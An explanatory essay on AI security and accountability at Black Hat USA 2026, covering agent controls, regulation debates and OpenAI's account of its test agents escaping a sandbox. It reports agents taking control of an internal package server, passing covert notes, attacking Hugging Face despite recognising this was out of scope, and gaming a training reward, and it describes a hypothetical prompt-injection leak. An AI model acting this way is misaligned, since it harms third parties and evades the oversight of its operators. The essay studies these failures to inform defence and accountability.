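# Black Hat USA 2026 and the question of who answers for AI security failures

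## The ESET argument and the terms needed to judge it

Black Hat USA is an annual computer security conference in Las Vegas where researchers present weaknesses they have found in software and hardware, and security companies sell their products. The 2026 conference ran from 1 to 6 August and focused mainly on artificial intelligence, especially AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, a command line or company accounts, to pursue a goal over several steps without a person directing each one.

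On 12 August, Tony Anscombe, chief security evangelist at the Slovak security company ESET, described the conference in *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), an article on ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity. He concluded that AI is "racing ahead of cybersecurity controls", and that what AI can do matters less than who is accountable when something goes wrong. A security control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm to a computer system, such as a restriction on who can open a file or a log of who opened it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences.

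### The conference

Jeff Moss founded Black Hat in 1997, and the British events company Informa now runs it. For the 2026 event at the Mandalay Bay resort, Black Hat (2026) announced more than 100 training courses over the first four days and more than 100 research talks, called Briefings, on the last two. Researchers submitted thousands of proposals. Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, writes in *Cybersecurity peer review powers Black Hat* (2026) that a review board separate from the organisers evaluates each one.

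The same programme had more than 120 sponsored sessions, and Black Hat's announcement describes only the Briefings as "peer-reviewed". A trade show ran next to the lecture rooms, and Black Hat's *The Business Hall* advertised more than 400 exhibitors there. A claim made at Black Hat may therefore have passed a review board or be part of a sales pitch.

The audience is a mix of independent researchers, company security staff, government officials and vendors. Hanselman (2026), in *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences*, gives a reported attendance of more than 23,000, a figure Black Hat (2026) also uses to attract sponsors for 2027. The year before, Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 "verified" attendees. Attendance probably grew, though the newer figure is not described as verified.

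### The argument, step by step

Most of Anscombe's article is a report on the week. Anscombe compares the opening talks by US officials to a party-political speech, and names as a highlight OpenAI's explanation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The argument about accountability takes up two paragraphs at the end.

Anscombe's argument starts by comparing an AI agent to an employee, a comparison Anscombe credits to David Weston of Microsoft and had also made in earlier talks. An agent logs in to systems, uses tools and inherits permissions much as an employee does, but it mostly lacks the oversight, policy and governance that an employee works under. Anscombe then objects to talk of "autonomous" attacks and of what AI "did", because "behind AI are humans setting the tasks and guardrails". Anscombe concludes that the technology is within human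 control and that people must take full responsibility for it. On this view, the owners of an AI system that is not under control should switch it off and put it back to work only with the right controls in place.

The comparison with employees works better for access than for accountability. A company can restrict an agent's account just as it restricts a clerk's. But a clerk also knows that they can be fired or taken to court, while an agent faces no such consequences. Supervising an agent more closely makes it easier to hold a person accountable, but not the agent itself. Anscombe blurs this distinction in the article's last sentence, which calls for controls that hold "the technology, and the humans behind it, accountable".

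Setting an agent's task also does not guarantee control over how the agent carries it out. Anscombe's remedy of switching the technology off partly supports this point, since nobody would need to switch off a technology that was always under control. Switching it off helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time and has the switch. Straiker, which sells a "kill switch" for agents, made having the switch a selling point. Its head of product, Parth Shah, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) that companies putting AI in their software cannot leave the switch with another firm in their supply chain.

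The article is an opinion piece that takes about three minutes to read. It contains no data on how many companies use agents or how many lack controls, and no analysis of any statute, contract or court case. Anscombe writes that the boundaries on AI use will stay blurred "without some form of regulation", but does not say what that regulation should be.

### ESET's commercial interest

ESET was selling AI security at the event. On 3 August, ESET (2026) announced three additions to ESET PROTECT, its security platform for businesses. One inspects the components an agent downloads and uses, another watches agents' behaviour and blocks suspicious actions, and the third checks what employees upload to AI tools and what comes back. The company promoted them at its stand in Las Vegas but did not release them until 30 September, when it also announced its AI security layer in Germany. Customers pay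 nothing extra for the features, so ESET and its resellers benefit indirectly. Ryan Grant, who manages ESET's business in the US and Canada, described this benefit as a chance to "grow recurring security services".

In May ESET (2026) committed €40 million to AI security and published figures from its own scanning. Since March it had scanned nearly 800,000 "skills", add-on components that instruct agents how to do particular tasks. It classed about 25,000 (3 per cent) as suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 (0.4 per cent) as malicious. Anscombe uses none of these figures in the article. They would help the argument only a little, because they count components in circulation and do not show how many companies run them or with what protection.

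ESET's commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but some features of its position count in its favour. Anscombe's article recommends no ESET product. In an earlier interview, Computer Weekly's *ESET*, Anscombe had already argued that agents, like employees, need limited permissions. Anscombe also told readers not to fear a "Terminator", because criminals still find plenty of badly secured systems without autonomous AI. ESET's *We’re at black hat® USA 2026* listed a talk that promised data showing that generative AI still mostly powers scams, phishing and disinformation. ESET would probably have chosen a different talk if it were trying to frighten its customers.

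Public bodies with nothing to sell had raised the same two worries. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on adopting agents. In its announcement, CISA (2026) listed "accountability gaps" among the risks, alongside privilege escalation, in which a program or user gains more access than intended. Agreement among informed people lends these worries some support, but it does not measure the risks.

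### Two claims

Anscombe makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that the use of AI is growing faster than the controls on it. A single break-in can show that a control was missing, but not that such gaps are common or growing. Showing that would require counts of companies using agents and of companies with working controls, preferably over time, and tests of whether existing controls stop anything.

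The other claim is that it is unclear who answers when AI fails. The evidence for judging this claim is in statutes, lawsuits, contracts, insurance policies and companies' own rules. Anscombe says "we" must take responsibility but doesn't specify who "we" are. There is a market for tools that address this question. Geordie AI, one of the exhibitors SiliconANGLE interviewed, makes software that finds the agents in a company and works out who is responsible for them. The interviewer, Jason English, is an analyst whose firm has several of the exhibitors as customers.

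Either claim could be true without the other. A company with no controls may be plainly liable for the result, and a careful company may still spend years arguing with its suppliers about who should pay. But poor record-keeping contributes to both problems. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a workshop, reports that participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because agents can act without a stable identity or a clear link to any organisation. Without a usable record, nobody can establish whose agent did the damage.

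### How an office agent gets its permissions

The office manager at an imaginary thirty-person architecture practice wants help with routine client messages, so she connects an agent to her work email and the firm's shared drive. A screen lists what the agent will be able to do, and she clicks "allow". The email and file services then issue an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to every request. From then on, the agent can open whatever she can open. Because she handles the payroll, that includes the salary list, even though answering clients never requires it.

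A few weeks later, an email arrives that looks like a question about a kitchen extension. It also contains an instruction, written in white on a white background below the question, to find the salary list and send it to an outside address. The agent processes the hidden text along with the rest of the message and sends the file. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

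Several controls might have prevented the leak. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. If the agent had had its own account with access only to client folders, it would have had no salary list to send. Human approval requires a person to confirm an agent's action before it takes effect. The office manager would have had to approve the outgoing email, which would have prevented the leak if she had checked the attachment first. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. It suits an agent that writes and tests code, but is of little use for one whose whole job is to send email. A log would not have prevented the leak, but it would have made it possible to identify afterwards which message caused it.

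### Who might have to answer

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. In the example, the office manager was responsible for the agent, meaning it was her job to look after it. The managing partner is accountable for letting staff connect agents to their accounts without any check, and has to explain that decision to the people whose salaries leaked and take the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty, or to obey a court order, for harm. The practice may be liable as a business, whatever the two individuals did. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* contains a similar division between the person who owns an agent's behaviour day to day, the executive or board member who answers for its governance, and legal liability.

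The attacker is the most obvious culprit, and may have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. But victims often cannot find the attacker, and when an agent goes wrong without outside help there is no attacker to find. That leaves five other candidates:

- The developer is the company that builds the AI model. It trains the model, and decides how thoroughly to test it against planted instructions before release.
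- The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to work, whether or not it built the model. The architecture practice is the deployer here, and it had the last word on what the agent could reach.
- The user gives the agent its task. In a small firm the user may also make the deployer's choices, as the office manager did with one click.
- The supplier of the surrounding software provides the program that connects the model to email and files, and chooses its default settings.
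- The breached organisation is the one whose systems or data the failure exposes. In the example it is also the deployer. In other cases it is a stranger to the agent, but it may have left a known flaw unrepaired, and it has duties to its own customers.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which makes that case simpler than most. More often the roles belong to separate companies. Analysts at SiliconANGLE compare this to the early years of cloud computing, when Amazon taught its customers that it would secure the cloud and they had to secure whatever they put in it. Agents spread authority over a longer chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers, and the analysts think the industry still needs to agree on how to divide accountability among them. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability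 vacuum*, add that agents act faster than people can intervene, and that the law developed around human decisions made one after another.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a more radical version of the worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it is deployed may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either would then be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so for some harms nobody deserves the blame. Medsker and Virmani offer a reply, though they do not mention Matthias by name. They think the word "autonomous" misleads people. Engineers mean that a system runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers after Kant mean the capacity to give oneself moral law, which no current AI system has. When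 an agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This is a more careful form of Anscombe's point, and a good answer to anyone who treats "the AI did it" as the end of an inquiry. It does not fully close Matthias's gap, because each of those people may have acted reasonably on what they knew, and it does not settle how to divide the blame among them. The law can sometimes avoid this difficulty by making a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault.

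## What speakers at the conference said

The first session dealt with whether the US government should write new rules for AI. Over the next two days, company security staff and outside analysts spent more time on the narrower problem of how an organisation can keep control of its own agents.

### The government keynote and panel

Sean Cairncross, the White House National Cyber Director, spoke on Tuesday 4 August in a conversation with Misha Laskin, chief executive of the AI company Reflection AI. He said a "regulatory regime" would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government had finished making it. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) both quote him in nearly the same words. CIO Dive (2026) paraphrases him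 more mildly, as warning about an "overly prescriptive" regime. His quoted words cover any regulatory regime, not only the overly prescriptive kind that hardly anyone would defend.

Cairncross wants a "flexible, adaptable structure", rather than rules, through which government and industry share information and react when something goes wrong. This structure is based on an executive order President Trump signed in June. The order directs national security agencies to design classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, and lets the government examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Developers take part voluntarily. CyberScoop reports that the White House pulled an earlier version of the order just before its planned release, and that the final version lacked some parts industry had opposed.

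On the day Cairncross spoke, the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Cairncross praised open models on stage and said the administration wanted American ones to win "preferential adoption by planet Earth", so the government is promoting a kind of model that its own tests exclude. Anscombe's advice to switch off a system that is not under control is also hard to apply to these models, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people run.

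On the panel of three officials that followed, Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called for "ruthless prioritization" now that AI systems are finding software flaws so quickly. Anscombe, who reports this in WeLiveSecurity, agrees with him. Andersen had used almost the same words about CISA's own work at a smaller event in Las Vegas before the conference opened. He said the agency was "ruthlessly prioritizing the types of things we're engaged in", down to how staff spent each hour, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Prioritizing is a sensible way to handle flaws, but Andersen's phrase also describes an agency that can no longer do everything it used to do.

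Andersen had already turned the method into a binding directive, which requires federal agencies to deal with some flaws first and put others aside, according to The Record's *CISA to transform how it assesses cyber vulnerabilities and risks, Andersen says*. The aim is to plan first for the most devastating attacks, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*. This approach deliberately leaves some known flaws open. If an attacker later uses one of them, the organisation will need a record of who decided to leave it and why.

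Katherine Sutton is Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Asked about the shortage of resources in cybersecurity, she answered that nobody wants a pediatrician performing heart surgery. Anscombe took this to mean that security teams lack specialists. Jon Oltsik, an analyst at theCUBE Research, made the same point in more detail. *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Villamil, 2026) reports his view that organisations will need people who can test AI applications by attacking them, and others who can follow changing regulations. The shortage affects accountability as well as defence. Human approval, for example, is a weak control if the approver cannot tell a safe action from a dangerous one.

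Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, represented the bureau on the panel. The FBI pointed to Operation Riptide, in which police arrested more than 200 people on suspicion of cybercrime. Arrests are the most direct way to hold attackers to account, but they do little when an AI agent causes damage without a criminal directing it.

### David Weston and the comparison with employees

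Anscombe credits the comparison between agents and employees to David Weston, who runs agentic security at Microsoft. Weston's keynote on Wednesday 5 August, "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap", was about the price of attacks.

Security people use the term "boundaries" for separate networks, identity checks, encryption and sandboxes. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) quotes Weston as saying that every control "relies on these not being easy to undermine". For decades, flaws in these boundaries were rare and hard to find, so attackers mostly went around them, for instance by tricking someone into giving up a password. AI has now made such flaws easier to find and exploit. Weston concluded that defenders will lose if they answer each flaw with a patch and each attack with a new detection method.

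Weston's alternative is to write software with fewer flaws. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent a common class of errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a program's logic can fail. In an interview at the conference, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), Weston cited Google, where memory errors made up about 75 per cent of vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20 per cent in 2025.

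The next day Yan Shoshitaishvili said that bugs remained after attempts to rewrite important C and C++ libraries in Rust. Weston had recommended formal verification because memory-safe languages leave other kinds of flaw in place. The two speakers are therefore closer than the technology research and advisory firm Forrester (2026) suggests when it presents Shoshitaishvili's account as a complication for Weston's message. If Weston is right, much of the responsibility for security moves from the companies that install patches to the companies that write the software.

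None of this compares an agent to an employee. The comparison is also missing from Forrester's account of the keynote, Plaskett's *Postcards From Las Vegas* (2026), and Bospar's *Why Comms Teams Should Pay Attention to Black Hat's AI Security Keynote* (2026). Anscombe introduces it with "in summary" and does not say at which session Weston made it. Weston may well have said something similar, but the wording is Anscombe's. In the passage that IANS quotes, Weston lists "policies, restrictions, auditing, compliance" among the things that slow defenders down. This is compatible with the view that agents need more governance, but it shows that Weston was thinking about the drawbacks of governance, which Anscombe leaves out.

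In its guidance on securing agents, Microsoft advises companies to treat an agent like "a junior employee", with clear guardrails and monitoring. Its product for this purpose, Agent 365, has been on general sale since May. Microsoft (2026) describes it as a "control plane for agents", meaning one place from which a company can see and manage them.

Other speakers in Las Vegas that week thought the comparison misleads people. One was Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian, who spoke at BSides Las Vegas, a community conference. According to SC Media (2026), he complained that people name agents and manage them like staff, giving them digital keys much as they give a new colleague a password. McDaniel would treat agents as disposable, like the temporary servers that cloud companies create and delete by the thousand, and thinks that "nothing that's not human should have a password".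 He would also check what an agent is trying to do each time it requests access.

Weston, as Anscombe summarises him, and McDaniel both want tighter access and closer supervision. They differ over what to do with an agent that misbehaves. A manager might retrain or discipline an employee, but McDaniel would delete the agent and start another, which leaves only the people who set it up to be questioned.

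### Identity, permissions and records

The most practical advice came from security leaders covered by IANS, a security research and advisory firm, during the conference. In IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, recommends three controls. Each agent should have its own identity, so that its actions do not appear under an employee's name. "You can't really authorize what you can't identify," Chantzis said. The agent's permissions should cover only its current task, and it should leave an audit trail of the tools, connectors and systems it used.

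The order of the three matters. If the architecture practice's agent had worked through the office manager's account, the log would have shown the office manager sending the salary list. The firm would need to give the agent a separate identity to limit it without limiting her, or to tell afterwards which of them had acted. According to SiliconANGLE's *agentic AI security requires human oversight* (2026), Oltsik puts another step before all three, because a company must find out which agents it has before it can govern any of them.

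The speakers did not want a person to approve everything. IANS advises automating defensive work that is frequent and easy to undo, and keeping human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or cause permanent damage. Chantzis suggested that a separate monitoring layer could judge an agent's requests for more access without stopping for a person at each step. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, agreed that defenders need AI to keep up with attackers who use it. But she warned companies against replacing interns and entry-level staff with it, because they would lose the people who might later supervise the work. That would worsen the shortage of specialists that Sutton described.

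Chantzis works for OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Forrester reports from OpenAI's presentation that none of the activity set off an alert. Staff pieced the events together afterwards from an enormous quantity of logs. An audit trail helps with accountability only if someone has the means to read it, and Forrester doubts that most companies could do what OpenAI did, since few have its computing power.

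Ben Hanson of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argued in a Black Hat talk that limiting permissions is not enough, because a series of permitted steps can produce a result nobody wanted. In one case he described, an agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The controls checked each step separately, and the delete command was allowed. SC Media quotes Hanson as saying that "we don't know how to govern agency". He thinks that trust in the agent should have fallen as the sequence went on, and that a system should also check whether an action fits the purpose of the task.

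At BSides, Emily Choi-Greene, chief executive of ClearlyAI, recommended giving each model one small job and assuming that an attacker will eventually manipulate it. This avoids Hanson's problem of working out what an agent intends, because an agent that can do very little cannot do much harm. But it also gives up one reason companies want agents, which is to complete long tasks from beginning to end.

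The clearest answer to who is accountable came after the conference, in theCUBE Research's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). *Black Hat 2026* says that the security team sets and enforces the controls, while the business unit that uses the agent stays accountable for the work and its results. It states that "delegating execution to software does not transfer that responsibility", so a finance department that hands its payments to an agent still answers for them.

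The arrangement also fails, they say, when an employee who looks after an agent changes jobs or leaves and the agent keeps its access with nobody watching it. A list of agents that omits their owners would not reveal this. The proposal improves on Anscombe's "we" by naming somebody, but it works only inside a single organisation and does not help divide the blame between that organisation and the company that built the model.

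### What analysts thought was missing

Montenegro and Ashley (2026), analysts at the advisory firm Futurum, come closest to supporting Anscombe in *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap*. They found that products on the trade-show floor mostly controlled technical details, such as which tools an agent may call. Very few dealt with what an agent may do in a business process, on whose authority, and "how a human stays accountable". They also complain that sellers used "agent" for several different things, from a coding assistant to an independent process with its own credentials, and offered the same controls for all of them. They criticize these controls for sitting "a level or two below where the risk actually lives", but do not dismiss the products as mere marketing.

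Forrester saw the same confusion in how companies organise the work. Teams responsible for AI security, AI governance, and risk and compliance overlapped all week, and it remained "unclear who owns this problem". Forrester was writing about one part of agent security, monitoring what agents intend. Its analysts had just presented a method for doing this, so the firm has some interest in calling the problem unsolved.

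Forrester also lists what the conference neglected:

- human risk, including deepfakes and the tricks that persuade people to hand over access
- critical infrastructure and the industrial systems that run it
- internet-connected devices
- browsers and mobile phones

The list also matters for AI, because agents work through ordinary computers and networks. If those systems are insecure, an agent can do damage without escaping from anything. An example of what Forrester meant came up the same week. Andersen said that water utilities had taken up much of CISA's time, after hackers who officials suspect are Iranian attacked utilities in at least seven states. The hackers targeted vulnerable industrial controllers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

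AI dominated the keynotes, the conversations and the trade show more than it dominated the research. Straiker's *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) counts 35 of the 121 Briefings, or 29 per cent, as directly relevant to AI security or to the use of language models in attacks. Straiker sells AI security, so it had no reason to undercount. The other 86 talks were on other subjects, including one on breaking into Samsung phones that Plaskett, a researcher at the security firm NCC Group, attended.

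Plaskett found much less about AI at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows Black Hat, and attributed this to the absence of vendors. A writer for the risk-rating company Black Kite (2026) attended eight randomly chosen DEF CON sessions and heard no speaker mention AI. Eight sessions are a small sample, but both accounts suggest that some of the attention to AI at Black Hat came from commercial interest. Montenegro and Ashley put investment in agent-security start-ups that week at more than $700 million.

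### Cairncross and Anscombe on regulation

Anscombe listened to the keynote and responded to Cairncross eight days later in WeLiveSecurity, mostly with irritation at the talk of American leadership. One company that the opening talks credited to American innovation is in London. After praising Andersen's priorities, Anscombe spends half a sentence on the case for regulation, arguing that without some, the limits on how people use AI "remain blurred".

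Cairncross's claim that rules would harm innovation has a long history in US politics. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer cited the US digital economy's gross output of more than $4 trillion in 2022, and argued that Europe had "decimated" its technology sector through over-regulation. The American sector is large, but that doesn't prove light regulation made it so, since Europe also differs from the US in its capital markets, languages and national laws.

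Research only partly supports Cairncross. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find mixed evidence that European technology rules reduced innovation. There is more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. This is a problem for a "flexible, adaptable structure", because companies cannot easily plan around an arrangement that is meant to change.

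At the conference, Andersen praised Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers, as a way to bring industry and government together. Five weeks later, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reported that the White House had narrowed it. The programme survived, and in October CISA was still explaining how it coordinated the discovery of flaws, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026). Supporters could call the change proof of flexibility, but it also created uncertainty for companies deciding how much to invest in taking part.

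The claim that rules will become outdated is stronger, but only for some rules. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the conference that the problems a year from now would be "very new and very different". A regulation that specified how to build a sandbox, or which tests a model must pass, could easily be out of date by then. But a duty to keep records, name a responsible person or report a serious break-in does not depend on how any particular model works. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is forty years old and still in use, although courts have had to debate what it covers.

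Cairncross's own government uses rules of this kind. Andersen's directive on priorities is binding, though only on federal agencies. In September, CISA was also completing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Congress had ordered that regulation in 2022, and the four-year wait supports Cairncross's complaint that rule-making is slow. But the rule still has a purpose, because the government still wants to hear about break-ins.

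A different weakness in Anscombe's argument is that blurred limits do not cause every failure. The voluntary programme does leave gaps, such as its exclusion of open-weight models. But in Plaskett's account of OpenAI's presentation, the model recognised that attacks on outside systems were out of scope, and continued because other agents were already making them. A regulation forbidding such attacks would not have made that limit clearer, though it could have exposed OpenAI to a penalty and so given it a stronger reason to contain the agents. Anscombe does not make this argument, or say which limits are blurred.

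Chris Inglis, who held Cairncross's job under President Biden, took a position between the two. He said at Black Hat on 5 August that government and industry should set standards for AI, reward responsible development and "establish reasonable liability". This answers much of Cairncross's objection, because a liability rule can make a company pay for harm without telling it how to build anything. Inglis was not enthusiastic about restricting AI. He compared it to a tsunami that nobody can stop, and praised Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could repair flaws. The hard part is deciding what counts as "reasonable", which SC Media's report of the talk does not define.

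Just before Weston's keynote, Black Hat's leadership warned that AI developers' marketing may be making regulation more likely, according to Bospar, a public relations agency. When a model breaks out and causes trouble, its developer tends to market the event as a sign of how capable the model is, and people in Congress read that marketing as a reason to regulate. By early September, Faegre Drinker was reporting a proposal for an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to the hacks.

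### How far to trust the speakers

Most of the speakers had something to sell or a policy to defend.

| Speaker | Role | Interest in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Cairncross | White House National Cyber Director | Defends the administration's decision not to regulate |
| Nick Andersen | Acting director of CISA | Carries out that policy while rebuilding the agency's staff |
| Katherine Sutton | Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy | Speaks for a department that competes for the same specialists |
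| Brett Leatherman | Head of the FBI's cyber division | Reports on the bureau's own results |
| David Weston | Head of agentic security at Microsoft | Microsoft sells tools for managing agents |
| Fotis Chantzis | Head of agent security at OpenAI | OpenAI sells agents and had just caused a major incident |
| Ben Hanson | Field technology chief at Zenity | Zenity sells security for agents |
| Chris Inglis | Former National Cyber Director | No longer has to defend government policy |

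The analysts also have commercial ties to the industry. Futurum discloses that it has worked for many technology companies, including some that Montenegro and Ashley mention, and theCUBE is a paid media partner of Black Hat. Their criticism of the trade show is somewhat more convincing because they were criticising possible clients.

The agreement among these people is some evidence that they are right, even when they have an interest in what they say. A White House official, an OpenAI employee and independent consultants all regard AI security as urgent. Several people with competing products think that companies need to know which agents they have and who owns them. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it separately, but they attend the same events, read the same reports and repeat one another's phrases. Sutton's analogy and the FBI's remarks are also second-hand,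 taken from a summary by Anscombe, who was arguing a case.

Statements like these show what practitioners and officials worry about, but not how common the problem is. Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that companies can manage agents if they have a strategy and the right balance of people, process and technology, but added, "I don't think a lot of companies are doing that". This is an experienced analyst's impression, with no figure to support it. Conference attendees are also unlikely to be typical. A regional clinic with no security team does not send anyone to Black Hat, and Montenegro and Ashley think attackers will increasingly look for organisations like that. Geller (2026), in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference*, found that everyone there wanted to know how AI would affect their work, but few people had clear answers.

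## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a record of decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Two OpenAI employees described the incident at Black Hat on 5 August, and the company published a 38-page technical report on 26 August. Most of the report is about the agents, but it also has dated entries on what employees noticed and decided in the nine weeks before the break-in. Those entries matter most to the question of who is accountable.

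The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each task requires an agent to use one particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet, so an agent that took control of it could too.

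The table lists the points at which somebody could have changed the outcome.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents get tasks they cannot complete and leave one another notes, using a credential they all share | Staff who built the tasks and set up the credential |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices | That team and its managers |
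| 27 June | A security alert leads to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | On-call staff and whoever they advised |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload Artifactory, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it | Leaders of the incident response |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests | Whoever approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Security staff at both companies |
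| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks whether its own data is safe | OpenAI's security staff |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI finds agents attacking its own systems and learns that they had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's responders |

### Impossible tasks and a shared credential

On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by blocking the agent's internet access. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but saved a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credential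 for the service.

The people who set up that credential knew that many agents would share it. Three months later, at Black Hat, OpenAI's head of agent security, Fotis Chantzis, recommended that every agent have a separate identity.

It is harder to blame anyone for the missing files. OpenAI writes that its training runs are too large for it to ensure that every task is solvable, but it had more warning about ExploitGym. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. In July, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Anyone who had checked the earlier results could have seen that some agents would be working for days on problems with no solution.

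Training also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that this kind of behaviour had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

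OpenAI could have read that reasoning earlier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made this criticism in an interview with Fortune. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's agents attacked his company, so he isn't neutral. But OpenAI partly concedes the point, because it says it had concentrated such monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research.

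### The first sighting

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Others got out through a separate web service that OpenAI provided. They found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did next. The team may not have known about the strangers' accounts, but it had seen enough to know that the sandbox was not containing the agents.

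An earlier response could have affected how the next model learned to behave. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which the programmer Simon Willison compiled from a video of the Black Hat talk. The model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier agents had left there. If OpenAI had responded to the team's observation by closing the board in May, this model would have trained without it.

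### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool reported network scanning from the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The decision not to stop the run is the hardest in the record to defend. Stopping it would have delayed a test. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had found the right cause. They knew that agents were communicating through a service meant for installing software, though they apparently did not know that the agents controlled it.

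OpenAI does not explain why, but the staff may have taken the scan for an agent doing its job in a closed environment, since a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. OpenAI also doesn't say who received the advice, or whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run themselves. But OpenAI could pause a model when it wanted to. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

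OpenAI describes the 27 June alert in one short paragraph of the technical report, but omits it from the table of key events at the end and from the 16-event timeline in the summary. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk also omits it. Forrester's analysts left the talk believing that the agents' activity had set off no alerts. OpenAI later reported three, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

### The outage and the restart

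Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. The next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with programs the agents had installed. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the route the agents had used. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

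The leaders of this response knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal server. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again eight days earlier. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the board as a side effect, but OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so the messages were probably still there.

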